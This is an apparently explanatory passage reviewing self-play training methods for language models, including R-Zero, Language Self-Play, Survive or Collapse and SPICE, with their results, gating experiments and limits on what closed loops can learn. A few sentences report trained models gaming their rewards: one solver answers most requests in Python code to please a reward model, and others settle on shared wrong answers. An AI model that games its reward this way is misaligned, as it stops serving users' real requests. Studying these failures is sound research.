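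R-Zero labels each question with the solver's most common answer. That label is most reliable when nearly all the answers agree, but R-Zero discards those questions as too easy. It trains on questions the solver answers inconsistently, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. If the proposer gets better at finding such questions, the labels may get worse.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to open-ended instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the instructions as the proposer and answered them as the solver, and an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, so it learned to write instructions that the solver handled badly. A KL penalty discouraged the proposer from using meaningless text to lower the solver's score.

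With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model beat its starting version on 40.6% of AlpacaEval prompts. A second model, trained with the same reward model on an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. Ties count separately here, so a model would win about 33% against itself. When Kuba and colleagues applied self-play to this second model, its win rate rose to 43.1%, a gain only slightly larger than the standard error. Most of the improvement came from Vicuna, a small subset of conversational prompts, while results on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, got worse.

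Some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense. With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for which the original model rated the clarity of the instruction and the quality of the answer. They say that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but their win rates are for final models and don't show how quality changed during training.

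For example, after 1,000 iterations the proposer asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's design put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times. The loop could correct this mistake only if the reward model recognized it. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's judgment limits how good the trained model can become.

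### Why self-written tasks can ruin a run

Absolute Zero's executor both screens tasks and marks answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated these functions to find out which one keeps training stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps to predict the output of Python programs it had written. A gate admitted a program to training only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposed program the system could parse entered training.

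They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward came from either a check against the program's real output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiments in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

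| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | None | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
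| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the solver learned Python almost as well from agreement as from real outputs. An agreement reward contains no information about which answer is right, so most of the improvement must have come from ability the model already had. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for correct outputs failed because the training pool filled up with programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals. A model can't learn to predict output that changes from run to run, even when its answers are marked accurately.

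Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate. That holds for Python but not for the artificial language, where solvers trained on real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. Programs in that language can't be ambiguous, so no gate is needed to exclude ambiguous ones. The tests in that language used 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about four points, so the 58% score without a gate is hard to distinguish from the 60% to 63% scores with one.

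They also found that, without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner on Python when the proposer's reward used real outputs. They suggest that this reward leads the proposer to write cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily. In the artificial language, however, the run that used real outputs in the proposer's reward ended at 38%, while the run that didn't ended at 18%. Using real outputs this way may therefore speed up a collapse without making the final result worse.

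Letting even a small share of invalid programs through the gate did damage that ordinary tests missed. When the gate admitted 5% of them, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy stayed at about 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the gate admitted 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%. Even then, an average that included other kinds of programming task was 33%, compared with 31% before training, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

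Under the strict gate, the proposer ran out of acceptable new tasks, and late in training fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the pool. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while the solver reused old tasks, and stopped improving after about step 440. In a run that loosened the gate at step 150, accuracy had fallen to 42% by step 450, compared with 67% under the strict gate. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks occasionally.

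Chat has no executor to filter prompts and answers. A judge can screen them instead, but it may be easy to mislead. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested judges on 150 examples designed to reveal biases about length, formatting and tone. GPT-5.1 gave the correct preference 54% of the time without written criteria and 75% with them. A proposer could write criteria along with each prompt, but those criteria would also need checking.

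### When a new round contains nothing new

A task can pass every check and still repeat what the model has already practised. Wang and colleagues designed their measure of new content, which scores each round with a small model trained on the previous one, to detect this. They call it the "learnable information gain". If $P_t$ is the distribution of questions and answers in round $t$, and the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain is

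$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of variety in a round. Suppose half of one round's questions are about triangles and half about prime numbers, and all of the next round's are about triangles. The KL divergence is $\log 2$, but entropy falls by the same amount, so the gain is zero. The measure therefore doesn't mistake a narrower selection of old material for something new.

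In Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run, the gain had run out by the time accuracy peaked, but accuracy began to decline only in round 9. They propose stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They also give more weight during training to questions and answers that are unfamiliar to the small model. They report the same rise, plateau and decline in five other methods.

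Yu and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained two mathematics models in a loop on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, accuracy had risen from 37.1% to 40.3% for the smaller model and from 45.3% to 50.6% for the larger one. Further rounds added little or lowered accuracy.

The researchers also measured how outside examples affect the variety of prompts that models write. When models wrote 1,000 prompts without examples, the Vendi score, or effective number of different prompts, was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. A set of 175 human-written tasks scored 20.0. Prompting a model with examples drawn from across that set raised the score to 29.1, while building on a single task gave a score closer to the original set's 20.0. A few good examples can therefore lead a model to write about subjects it would otherwise rarely choose. The experiment didn't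 test whether training on the prompts helped.

### Drawing tasks from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a much larger source of outside material, a set of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage from one of them and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver must answer without seeing the document. Liu and colleagues argue that this fixes two weaknesses of closed loops: errors in the model's own questions and answers build up over time, and a proposer with no information beyond the solver's can't write questions that really challenge it.

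The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is right half the time. Over 640 training steps, average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Two models from another family gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. SPICE also outperformed R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models when Liu and colleagues ran the published code for those methods.

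Both the proposer and the solver improved during training. Liu and colleagues tested later proposers against a fixed solver, whose success rate fell from 55% to 35%. They also tested later solvers on a fixed proposer's questions, and the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. Without documents, the model improved less. The supply of documents was still limited, and at 128 documents per step, training used each one about four times on average.

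The documents bring in facts, but the solver has no access to them. Its only feedback is whether its answer matched the one from the document. When a question has four answer options, that feedback can teach the solver a new fact, because a guess will be right about a quarter of the time. On an open question, the solver gets no useful signal if it never produces the right answer. The tests measured reasoning, so the gains don't show how many new facts the solver learned.

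Other systems bring in outside material in other ways. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written training questions but trains the model with access to a search tool. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer human-written examples and trains the solver on human and synthetic tasks of medium difficulty.

### Does a closed loop add information?

In one sense it can't. Let $W$ stand for facts about the world and $\theta_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds. If everything in those rounds comes from the starting model $\theta_0$ and random sampling, the data-processing inequality gives

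$$I(W;\theta_t)\le I(W;\theta_0)$$

where $I$ measures how much the model's parameters reveal about those facts. Writing more prompts doesn't change this limit.

The inequality doesn't measure what a model can do with the information it has. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but working out that move can take enormous computation. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by practising against itself with only the rules. Similarly, a program and its input determine the output, so running the program reveals no new fact about the world, but it gives the model a correct answer that the model might have been unable to work out. Absolute Zero's executor can supply almost unlimited answers of this kind, so Liu and colleagues' claim that closed loops must stall is less convincing for tasks that a program can check.

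Calculation can fix mistakes like the submarine one. Each ten metres of water adds about one atmosphere of pressure, so a model that has learned this can work out that the pressure at 100 metres is about 11 atmospheres. A loop that rewarded careful calculation could teach it to do this reliably. But if a model had never learned that hot water shrinks wool, it would need to get that fact from a document, an experiment or a person.

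Much of what a chat model needs to know is about people, such as what a grieving friend would want to read in a letter. The judge can't calculate this, so it must have learned it from people. Self-written prompts can give the model more practice at applying people's preferences, but they can't reveal whether it has misunderstood those preferences or which requests people actually make. Kuba and colleagues suspect that their model got worse on typical chatbot requests because its proposer had drifted towards writing neat, structured instructions.
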